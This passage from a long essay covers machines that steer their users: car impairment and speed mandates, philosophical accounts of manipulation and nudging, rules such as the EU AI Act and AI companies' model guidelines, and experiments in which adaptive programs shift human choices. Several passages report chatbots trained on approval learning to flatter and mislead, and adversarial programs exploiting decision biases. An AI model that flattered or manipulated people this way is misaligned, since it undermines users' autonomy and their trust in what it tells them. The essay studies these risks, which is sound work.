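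For speed, manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a limiter. Drivers must be able to exceed the limit and to switch the system off, but it turns back on each time they start the car. The rules therefore go no further than the fifth step, and a manufacturer can meet them by using the kind of sound warning that drivers in the Leeds study disliked. The regulation also requires two brief takeovers, emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping, and drivers can override both.

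The United States has ordered a more forceful system but has not put it into effect. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that can "prevent or limit" the car's operation if it detects an impaired driver or a blood alcohol level over the legal limit. The detection must be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years.

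NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for the rule. The agency knows of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. It also has not decided what a car should do after detecting impairment. Preventing the car from starting is likely to be effective, but a car that stops in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the law aims to prevent. NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October, as Fix complained in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

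Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", a phrase that covers two fears. One is that the government could turn off cars remotely. Kelley Blue Book's *Explaining the Car Kill Switch* reports rumours of this and quotes a congressman, Keith Self, repeating the claim, but the law's definition of the technology does not call for remote control. The other fear is that a car could disable itself after classifying its driver as unfit, and Kelley Blue Book accepts that the law arguably does create a kill switch in this sense.

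Congress has so far kept the requirement. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). McGreevy reports in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (2026) that Scott Perry, a Republican, has continued to push a repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost.

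Emergency braking, a much less personal form of takeover, is also behind schedule in the United States. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's head, who said the technology had progressed less than expected, and a safety group that called the delay unnecessary.

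### Protecting the driver and protecting other people

Paternalism is overriding someone's wishes for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he allowed a bystander to pull back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they do not want to fall into the river. This reasoning also fits the unconscious pilot. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the person and let them choose, unless they are a child, delirious or too absorbed to think.

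On this view, it may be fair to use force on a driver who is falling asleep, because they probably don't want to crash and could kill someone else. The seat-belt interlock had a weaker justification. A belt mainly protects the person who wears it, and most of the drivers the interlock stopped were awake and had chosen not to wear one. An unbelted passenger can be thrown against other people in a crash, but going unbelted endangers strangers far less than drunk driving does.

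According to NHTSA, 12,429 people died in the United States in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all road deaths. Some of them were the drunk drivers, but the others had not agreed to the risk, and a warning that a drunk driver can ignore does little to protect them.

State courts and licensing authorities already require many convicted drunk drivers to use interlocks, which keep a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving reports that interlocks have blocked 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk since 2006 (*In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006*, 2026). Walford puts the figure for 2025 alone at more than 336,000 (*In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, 2026). Blocked attempts don't equal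 prevented crashes, because one person may try several times in an evening. But NHTSA considers the devices proven to prevent drunk driving by people with previous convictions.

A convicted driver has given the state a specific reason to distrust them, but Section 24220 would apply to everyone who buys a new car, most of whom have never driven drunk. Protecting others can justify this broader requirement too, as it justifies airport screening, but the justification then depends much more on how often the system is wrong.

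### Narrow force and broad steering

Slight influence over much of a person's life may threaten autonomy more than force, which is easy to recognise. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit restricts its driver far more firmly than an assistant that slightly influences most of its user's day, but it affects far fewer decisions. The driver knows about the limit, can plan around it and is still free to decide where to go and why, whereas the assistant never does anything obvious enough for its user to object to.

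The history of the interlock supports this argument. Open force can still do harm, but its openness lets people organise against it. Motorists knew exactly what was stopping them, and Congress abolished the requirement within about a year. A car that had used subtler means to get people to buckle up might have provoked less opposition.

The argument has a limit, though, because a narrow rule can do great harm in a rare case. Someone may need to drive away from a wildfire or a violent partner after two glasses of wine, and the sensor can't distinguish this from any other attempt at drunk driving. An emergency override would help, and the car could record its use so that the driver has to justify it later. Some drunk drivers would abuse the override, and a trial could measure how many before any general requirement takes effect.

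False alarms are a more common problem. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes. This range seems low, and the agency doesn't explain how it was reached. A system that judged every trip with that accuracy would make about 227 million mistakes a year.

Nearly all of these would affect sober people. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. A system that classified both impaired and sober drivers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would catch almost all of those episodes, but it would also stop about 227 million sober trips. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober, and a sober driver who makes three trips a day would lose about one trip a year. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim close to that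 accuracy. For now, this is a better objection to the mandate than any appeal to liberty, because even someone who accepts forcibly stopping drunk drivers has reason to reject stopping so many sober ones.

Accuracy matters less for milder responses such as warnings, because a mistake only means that a sober driver hears a needless chime. A designer can therefore match the strength of the response to how certain the reading is. For example, a car could give a warning at a 60 per cent chance of impairment and refuse to start only when a second, independent test agrees. The drawback is that requiring a second test allows more drunk drivers to drive.

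Even an accurate system may weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. A driver whose car always checks for alcohol may stop asking whether they are fit to drive and treat the engine starting as proof that they are, which would be dangerous whenever the sensor missed something. The law can make matters worse by leaving all the blame with the person. Ito told the forum that people who study automated vehicles speak of a "moral crumple zone", in which a driver who is supposed to supervise a car on a dull road, and realistically cannot keep paying attention, remains responsible if it crashes. If a manufacturer's system can overrule the driver, it seems fair that the manufacturer should answer for at least the decisions the driver could not change.

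The remaining worry is that the technology will gradually be extended to other uses. *Defining “Impairment”*, from the Substack newsletter uncoveredinvestigates, raises the question of whether "impairment" will stretch from alcohol to prescription drugs, fatigue, distraction and general fitness to drive. The wording of section 24220 partly supports this concern, because one of its two options covers any driver who "may be impaired" and doesn't mention alcohol. Some extension might be welcome, since a sleeping driver is as dangerous as a drunk one. But an insurer or a police force might want the same readings for purposes unrelated to preventing crashes.

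Extension can be stopped, as the ban on interlocks showed, and legislators can make it harder in advance. The EU regulation requires drowsiness and distraction systems to keep their data within a closed loop in the car, delete it immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties. This restricts what others can learn from the cameras, but it would not stop a later law from connecting them to the brakes.

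## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A car that refuses to exceed the speed limit takes an option away from its driver. Most adaptive systems leave the options in place and try to influence which one the user chooses. To get a tired driver to stop, a car could display a graph of the driver's recent steering (persuasion) or preselect the next rest stop (a nudge). It could also show a photograph of the driver's children when the driver is likely to be least resistant. Many people would call this manipulation, even though the photograph is genuine and stopping is a good idea. Philosophers disagree about what would make it manipulation.

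### Rival accounts of manipulation

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle surveys the main definitions of manipulation. One is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without engaging their deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't. Taken strictly, this definition excludes most everyday manipulation, because tactics such as guilt trips work only if the other person thinks about the guilt. If it is widened to cover any non-rational influence, it becomes too broad, and even graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation.

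People can manipulate others even with rational arguments. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Moti Gorin's example of James, who will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist, so he gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped. James's plan depended on Jacques's reason rather than bypassing it.

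If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, a program without intentions can manipulate people just as a person can. Some newer versions of this account exclude such programs by requiring intention. Massimo Renzo, for example, defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. By his definition, a recommender that interfered in the same way through trial and error would not be manipulating them.

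Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition covers a car display that overstates the speed, because the driver never notices any influence to resist.

Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation is open. In an example from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another case, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her plan not to have children.

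Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether one person manipulated another would then depend on how alert the target was, and governments might conclude that they should train the public to be more alert instead of regulating the manipulators. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that a failed attempt is still an attempt, and that Janice gave in to open pressure. The second reply works less well for Zaire, since nobody is pressuring her the way Janice's father pressures Janice.

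*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* quotes a fuller definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which also requires the influence to be intentional. A recommender that picks up a hidden cue by accident would therefore not be manipulating anyone, but a company that discovered the cue and deliberately kept using it would be.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. But nagging is also a familiar form of manipulation, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone need not trick anyone.

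How the trickery account of manipulation applies to software depends on whose standard determines that a belief or emotion is faulty. If the manipulator has to regard it as faulty, a program with no view on the matter cannot manipulate. If it only has to be faulty in fact, the account extends more easily to a recommender that makes people angrier than the facts justify.

The pressure account fits nagging much better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees to take it. The patient could refuse but would find it awkward. Pressure does not explain Iago's manipulation, however, and most proponents of the account claim only that some manipulation takes this form. Software can apply pressure without intending anything. But a chime that sounds until a speeding driver slows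 down also applies pressure, and few people would call it manipulative. Joel Rudinow's early account excludes the chime because it counts pressure as manipulation only when it is aimed at a supposed weakness in the target.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk calls this the "indifference view". On this view, Janice's father is manipulative if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her a reason to stay at home. James arguably is too, since he would presumably have been just as happy to use bad arguments if they had worked.

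The definition is very broad. It covers parents distracting a toddler instead of explaining, much ordinary selling, and some coercion. Klenk accepts this drawback because, on this view, calling something manipulation doesn't by itself mean that it is wrong.

This account gives the strongest grounds for calling adaptive systems manipulative. A program that selects messages by how many people click on them is designed to work without regard to reasons. Klenk suspected that machines might be able to influence people only in this way, since most could not represent cause and effect, let alone one thing's being a reason for another. Chatbots have weakened that argument, because they can now state and compare reasons well. But a chatbot trained solely on approval learns to give good reasons only when they please people, so its ability to reason does not make its influence careful.

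The accounts also give different results for the car:

| Account | Photograph of the children, shown when resistance is lowest | Chime that repeats until the driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose reading | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the driver can't tell why it appeared then | No |
| Trickery | Only if it causes more fear than the danger warrants | No |
| Pressure | Yes, if it plays on a weakness | Yes, unless pressure must target a weakness |
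| Carelessness | Yes, if the designers chose it only because it works | Yes, if they chose it only because it is hard to bear |

Some philosophers have tried to unite these ideas. In 2025 Noggle proposed that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, with trickery producing a faulty belief or emotion and pressure getting people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees.

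The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's most useful suggestion for automated systems is to look at how much care the designers took. An algorithm could count as manipulative if its designers did not do enough to keep it from finding manipulative methods, even if they never wanted it to find them. This approach avoids attributing a mind to the software and stops a company from excusing itself by saying the software found the method on its own.

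### Four things to check

Auditors need a sign of manipulation that is easier to observe than carelessness. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* breaks manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. One of its examples is a recommender that leads people into a long video series and benefits from the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the time already spent on it.

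The site has an incentive if it scores better when viewers continue for this reason, and the causal diagrams described earlier can help establish whether it does. In the sense used here, a system intends an effect if it produces the effect through something like planning and not by chance. This doesn't require a mind. One sign of intent would be that the recommender found another way to hold viewers if long series stopped holding them.

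Covertness is the degree to which viewers are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They can see the series, but they may not know why the site offered them the first episode. Asking viewers is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may be mistaken, or the question itself may prompt them to agree that something influenced them. The designers may not fully understand the system either.

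Judging whether a recommender harms its viewers requires a baseline. If the baseline is the viewer's state before using the site, any significant change counts as harm, including what people learn from the news. If the baseline is what would have happened without the recommender, someone has to decide whether the alternative is a random selection, a rival site or no site at all.

None of the four is enough alone. A system may never act on an incentive, and a program that picks at random could do something manipulative by accident. The authors think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that people who are aware of an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion seems too broad, since Janice notices what her father is doing and doesn't welcome it, but can still go to New York.

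The paper also suggests asking people about their preferences directly. A site could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Users, rather than outsiders, would then judge what counts as harm. But a site that earns money from viewing time has a reason not to ask, and users whose tastes it has already changed may approve of the result.

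### A nudge that follows the person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term "nudge", required that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging its customers, who can still reach the cake. Surgeons can also nudge patients by how they describe an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than one described as having a 10 per cent fatality rate, although the two are the same.

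Defenders of nudges often say that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at the front and a surgeon describing a risk has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The surgeon still has to choose an order, but giving both figures in whatever order helps the patient understand the risk is much easier to defend than giving only the figure that produces the desired answer.

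*‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) examines software that continually adjusts its display to an individual user, unlike a cafeteria, which shows everyone the same display. Yeung treats regulation as a control system with three parts, which gather information, set a standard and change behaviour. A speed hump's standard is fixed in advance, so it slows down ambulances as well as speeding cars. Drivers are free to ignore Google Maps, but if they miss a turn, it calculates a new route from their position and the latest traffic.

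A hypernudge is a nudge of this second type. The system adjusts what it shows in response to the person's behaviour and to trends among all its users, and it sends data back to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. Yeung considers this a soft but extraordinarily strong form of power. A hypernudge can also reach far more people, since a single change at Facebook can affect millions while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

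In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. He argues that personalisation is not what makes hypernudges distinctive. In one programme, American high-school students received text messages that differed according to whether they had not started, partly finished or completed their application for financial aid. The messages were personal, but they needed only a short script and changed only at set intervals.

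A hypernudge responds to refusal with another nudge, whereas a speed hump does nothing more to a driver who has crossed it fast. The nudging continues until the person accepts or stops using the service. Leaving Google Maps is easy, but leaving a social network may mean losing touch with people. The system is also hard to understand. A 2014 estimate attributed 75 per cent of the variation in Facebook's feed to five variables, while a Facebook engineer had put the number of variables at up to 100,000. Giving users control of a few variables would help only if those variables had a large effect on the feed.

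Does a hypernudge differ from an ordinary nudge in kind, or only in strength? Suppose that one standard prompt gets 20 out of every 100 tired drivers to stop. If fitting the prompt to each driver raises the number to 30, personalisation has only made it stronger. Now suppose that the car keeps the standard prompt's success rate but tries a different version each time the driver refuses. If every attempt has a fresh 20 per cent chance of success, the share of drivers who have stopped after ten attempts is

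1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 out of 100, although no single prompt was stronger than the first. Real drivers would not respond so neatly, because those who refuse several times are probably harder to move. But the example shows why responding to refusal matters more than personalisation. The system is correcting an error, as cruise control does, and the error is the driver's decision.

This still isn't control if a driver with a good reason to continue can refuse all ten times without much trouble. It also matters whose target the system pursues. Google Maps keeps redirecting a driver who goes the wrong way, but towards a destination that the driver chose and can change. A shopping site that keeps rearranging its offers until the customer buys something is pursuing a target that the customer didn't choose.

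Personalisation can also change the kind of influence by fitting the message to a weakness. The car might learn that one driver stops when she sees the steering trace, the evidence she finds clearest, and that another stops only when a photograph makes him anxious about his family, the fear he finds hardest to resist. On Rudinow's account, only the second driver is manipulated. The software uses the same method in both cases and records the same success, so the record of who stopped would not show the difference.

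### When manipulation is wrong

Most philosophers do not think manipulation is always wrong on balance. For example, an interrogator may be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a presumption against manipulation. This presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as misdirection in games, and stronger reasons can outweigh it in others.

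Harm explains only part of the presumption against manipulation, since people also object to manipulation that benefits them. Another explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, but it can also support a choice that someone made autonomously. For example, if Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, Irving might manipulate her into keeping to her decision, although it would be better to find an honest way to support it. Sarah Buss argues more generally that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that some of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable.

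A third explanation is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This describes click-driven software almost literally, because its score depends on how many people respond to a reason, not on whether the reason is good. The result may still be fine. If the steering trace gets a driver to stop, the driver has acted on a good reason, whatever the software was optimising. But the driver can't rely on getting good reasons, since the same software would switch to a bad one as soon as that worked better.

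### Rules for designers

Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for designers in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999). Several apply ordinary ethics to machines. If it would be wrong for a person to persuade someone of something, it is wrong to build a device that does so, and the device must not misinform people to achieve its aim. Creators are also responsible for unintended outcomes that were reasonably predictable. This last principle has held up well. Experiments have now shown that chatbots trained on approval can learn to flatter and mislead, so a company that trains one this way would struggle to argue that it could not have predicted the result.

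Their "golden rule" is that creators should never try to persuade people to do something that they themselves would not consent to be persuaded to do. It would stop a designer who keeps their own children off an app from making it irresistible to other people's children, if the designer would refuse the same treatment. But the rule depends too much on the designer's tastes. A keen runner who is happy to be pushed to run every day might build an app that also pushes people with bad knees. The rule also concerns what people are persuaded to do more than how they are persuaded. Most car designers would consent to being persuaded to stop when tired, but might still object to the photograph.

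Another principle requires creators to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except when disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The exception suits a game that adjusts its difficulty without telling the player, but it is dangerous as a general rule. Disclosure undermines an influence mainly when people would act differently if they knew about it, and those people have the most reason to want to know.

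The exception may also be less necessary than it seems. Mills points to several experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them, although Yeung cites Luc Bovens's remark that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". If a nudge still works when people know about it, its designer has no reason to hide it. Nobody had tested disclosed hypernudges when Mills wrote, and a system that changes every few minutes is harder to disclose than a cafeteria's layout.

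Andreas Spahn's *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?* (2012) applies discourse ethics to persuasive technology. Discourse ethics, which Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed, starts from what people commit themselves to when they talk to each other. A speaker who tells a driver "you should stop" implicitly claims to be understandable, truthful, sincere and entitled to give the advice, and the driver can challenge any of these claims. Habermas contrasts such communication with strategic action, which aims only at getting a result.

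Spahn concludes that persuasion should rest on the user's actual or presumed consent, leave users as much autonomy as possible, and ideally make itself unnecessary. A fitness app would meet that last standard when its user no longer needed reminders. Unlike the golden rule, the standard gives designers a practical test. Many commercial products would fail it, because a company that sells subscriptions loses money when users outgrow its app. The test works less well for drowsiness warnings, because people will continue to need them.

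The requirement that users can challenge a claim suits chatbots better than chimes, because a driver can ask a chatbot why it recommends stopping but can't ask a chime why it sounded. The conversation meets Spahn's standard only if the driver's answer can change the recommendation. Like Ana's friend who had settled on the conclusion beforehand, a chatbot that uses each objection only to choose its next argument is acting strategically, even if it is polite and truthful.

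In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (2016), Oliviero Stock, Marco Guerini and Fabio Pianesi studied what persuasion people find acceptable. They presented people with moral dilemmas that varied in who did the persuading, the strategy used and the circumstances. People tended to dislike the general idea of persuasion by machines, but this attitude did not predict how they judged specific cases. Individuals also differed systematically in their judgments, and the researchers proposed that a system could use these differences to adapt its strategy to each person.

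The first finding gives regulators reason to be careful with surveys that ask only whether machines should persuade people. The proposal to adapt is more troubling. A system that learned which methods each person found acceptable could use this knowledge to avoid offending them, but also to find the method they were least likely to resist. People's tolerance for a method isn't evidence that it is legitimate, especially if they have judged its use on someone else and never had to notice it being used on them.

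### Where current rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
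2. It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm.

The words "or the effect" extend the law to distortion that nobody planned, which matters for software that learns. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. In this respect, the law is closer to the view that focuses on designers' care than to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

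The harm threshold makes the ban much narrower than any of the philosophical accounts. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the chatbot is unlikely to cause them significant harm, so the ban does not cover it. The photograph of the driver's children would be lawful under this provision for the same reason. A legislature has good grounds for such a threshold, since a ban on all careless influence would outlaw much of advertising. But the threshold means the Act offers little protection to people who object to the method and have suffered no serious harm.

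The Act is also hard to apply to small harms. Under its preamble, harm can accumulate over time, but a regulator would have to show that a long series of trivial recommendations led someone to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The regulator would need the same baseline that computer scientists have struggled with, and the company holds most of the evidence.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, began project P7008 on nudging by robots and autonomous systems in 2017. The project description defines nudges to include hidden as well as open suggestions and manipulations, so a design can be a nudge by this definition without meeting Thaler and Sunstein's conditions. The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) recommends that users opt in to nudging, be able to recognise it, and be able to check the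 facts behind a nudge before accepting or rejecting it. These measures protect users from small influences that fall below the European threshold. They would be hard to apply to a feed in which every item is a nudge, because nobody could check them all.

AI companies also set rules for their own models. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, prohibited a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda. It listed psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. A rule about the model's own agenda is not enough by itself, because a sales chatbot that wears down a customer is pursuing the shop's agenda rather than its own.

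The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models focuses on the means of influence. Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and sound arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules resemble the trickery account, in which an emotion is faulty only if it doesn't suit the situation. They would permit the photograph if the danger to the driver were real and the timing did not exploit a weak moment.

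The constitution also includes a warning sign for manipulation. Claude should suspect it is manipulating someone if it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing them, or if they would be upset to find out. This test works well for hidden influence but is less reliable for open pressure, since Janice's father might be comfortable explaining what he was doing. Unlike the European ban, the test applies even when no harm follows. But the model has to apply it to itself, and a model that has learned in training to please people may not recognise that it is influencing them.

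## How far machines can steer people in experiments

The case for restricting machines that influence people depends partly on how effective they are. Researchers have measured this in computer games that last a few minutes, in trials of nudges and in conversations with chatbots. In one game, a hidden machine moved players almost exactly where the mathematics predicted. At the other extreme, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinion.

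### A bar on a screen

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a black bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position set a number, *h*, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A machine set a second number, *m*, which participants could not see. The bar's height depended on both numbers through a cost function, a formula for how badly the person was doing:

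c_H(h, m) = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a different cost function to minimise:

c_M(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm

The bar would vanish if *h* were 0.1 and *m* were 0.7, but the machine's cost is lowest when both numbers are 0. Each side controls only one of the numbers, so the outcome depends on how the machine responds to the person.

If the machine holds *m* at −0.2, the person gets the smallest bar at *h* = −0.2. In the first experiment, the machine adjusted *m* at seven speeds to reduce its own cost. At the highest speed it copied the cursor at once, so *m* always equalled *h*. The person then did best at *h* = 0.2, with a smaller bar than before. Fast adaptation gave the person the advantage because moving the cursor now changed both numbers.

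In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted when *m* changed and chose its best response to that estimate. This helped the person further but left the machine worse off.

In the third, the machine committed to a rule that set *m* as a fixed multiple of *h*, and it judged each rule by its own cost once the person had responded. Suppose the rule is *m* = (5/11)*h*. The two terms in the person's cost function that contain only a single *h* or *m* then cancel:

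(2/15)h − (22/75)(5/11)h = (2/15)h − (2/15)h = 0

The remaining expression is about 0.397*h*² + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0. The rule then sets *m* to 0 as well, which is the machine's best possible outcome. A person who wanted to raise *m* to 0.7 would have to move the cursor to 1.54, well off the screen.

The formulas give these results for the four cases:

| What the machine does | Person's best position | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
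|---|---|---|---|
| Holds *m* at −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the cursor | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Responds to its estimate of the person (*m* ≈ 1.35*h*) | 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Commits to *m* = (5/11)*h* | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine could search for the last rule without knowing the person's cost function. It began by copying the cursor, then played ten pairs of 20-second trials. In each pair it tried two slightly different multiples, compared its own costs and adjusted the multiple to reduce them. Over the ten pairs, participants' positions shifted significantly from 0.2 towards 0. By the end, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, although its multiple had not fully settled at 5/11.

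Chasnov and colleagues describe this as effectively controlling people's actions. It fits the strict sense of control for this one action, because the machine would search for a new rule if a participant's responses moved the outcome away from its target. But with only 20 people, a statistical test could easily fail to detect a modest gap between the theory and what people did. Participants also had no reason to care where the cursor was, apart from its effect on the bar, and the session took less than 15 minutes.

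In principle, a participant who realised that the machine was learning from their responses could have resisted by moving to positions that made its preferred rule work less well. The machine could then have accounted for that strategy, the person for the machine's new strategy, and so on without end. Chasnov and colleagues did not observe this, possibly because both people and machines have limited computing power.

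### The same tools in the person's service

A machine can also use a person's responses to find out what the person wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested this on 140 people, who tried to keep a circle on a screen small. This time the person and the machine had to minimize the same quantity, ½*h*² + ½*m*² in the simplest version, but only the person could see it.

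Each round of the simplest version had two trials. In one, the machine held *m* still and recorded where the person settled. In the other, it tied *m* to the cursor, so moving the cursor also moved *m*. Suppose the machine has set *m* at 0.6 when the best value is 0. Once *m* is tied to the cursor, it equals *h* + 0.6. The person gets the smallest circle by moving *h* to −0.3, which brings *m* to 0.3. The machine uses 0.3 as its new estimate, and in the next round the person brings it to 0.15.

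In theory, the error halves every round. Results for 80 people who started from eight different points closely matched simulations. The method also worked for 60 other people in harder versions of the task, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers.

Both methods tie the machine's action to the person's and learn from the response. In the earlier experiment, the machine used the response to better meet its own objective. Here, it uses the person's pull to infer where it should go, so a person with a different goal would pull it somewhere else. It therefore passes the earlier test, because it changes its target to match the person's instead of trying to change the person back.

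The main limitation is that the experimenters told people what to want. Isa and colleagues suggest trying the method on exoskeletons, wearable machines that help people walk, because walkers are known to minimise the energy they use and researchers can measure that energy. A recommender has no comparable measure of what its users want, and a user may want one thing this evening and another next month.

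### Twenty-five rewards on each side

People in the cursor experiments saw the effect of every movement immediately. In most decisions, people see only the results of the option they chose, which gives a machine another way to steer them.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to steer people's choices. Each participant would choose 100 times between two options and win one cent whenever the chosen option carried a reward. Competitors would try to make participants favour one option, but had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. They could fix the schedule in advance or write a program that placed each reward based on the participant's earlier choices. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare "choice architecture", which relies on psychological rules of thumb, with "choice engineering", which relies on mathematical models of how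 people learn.

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The winner, described by Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, came from the architects' side. It rested on a hunch that people like regular patterns, and it worked as follows:

1. At first, every second click on the target side pays.
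2. The gap between rewards slowly lengthens until only every fifth click pays, and then shortens again.
3. If the participant tries the other side, the pattern stops, and it resumes only after they return to the target side.
4. The other side's rewards fall on trials when the participant is likely to choose the target side, or in the final trials.

The 262 people who faced two nearly identical versions of this algorithm chose the target side 69.8 per cent of the time. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. The difference is only three or four cents, but it is about an eighth of what the first group earned. People who faced the competing algorithms generally won more.

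Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity even when it brings no extra money. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the algorithm's effectiveness. Because the algorithm hid the other side's rewards, the target side did pay better in the participants' experience. The researchers acknowledge this self-reinforcing effect and say they cannot tell whether predictability, a feeling of control or lower risk attracted people. An algorithm that hid rewards in the same way but paid irregularly on the target side would help separate these explanations.

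### Adversaries trained on human data

With enough data, designers can steer people without relying on a hunch about psychology. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already produced almost the same bias in the same task with a more general method. They first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played under ordinary reward schedules. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against the imitation many thousands of times. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, those people chose the side it was steering them towards 70 per cent of the time.

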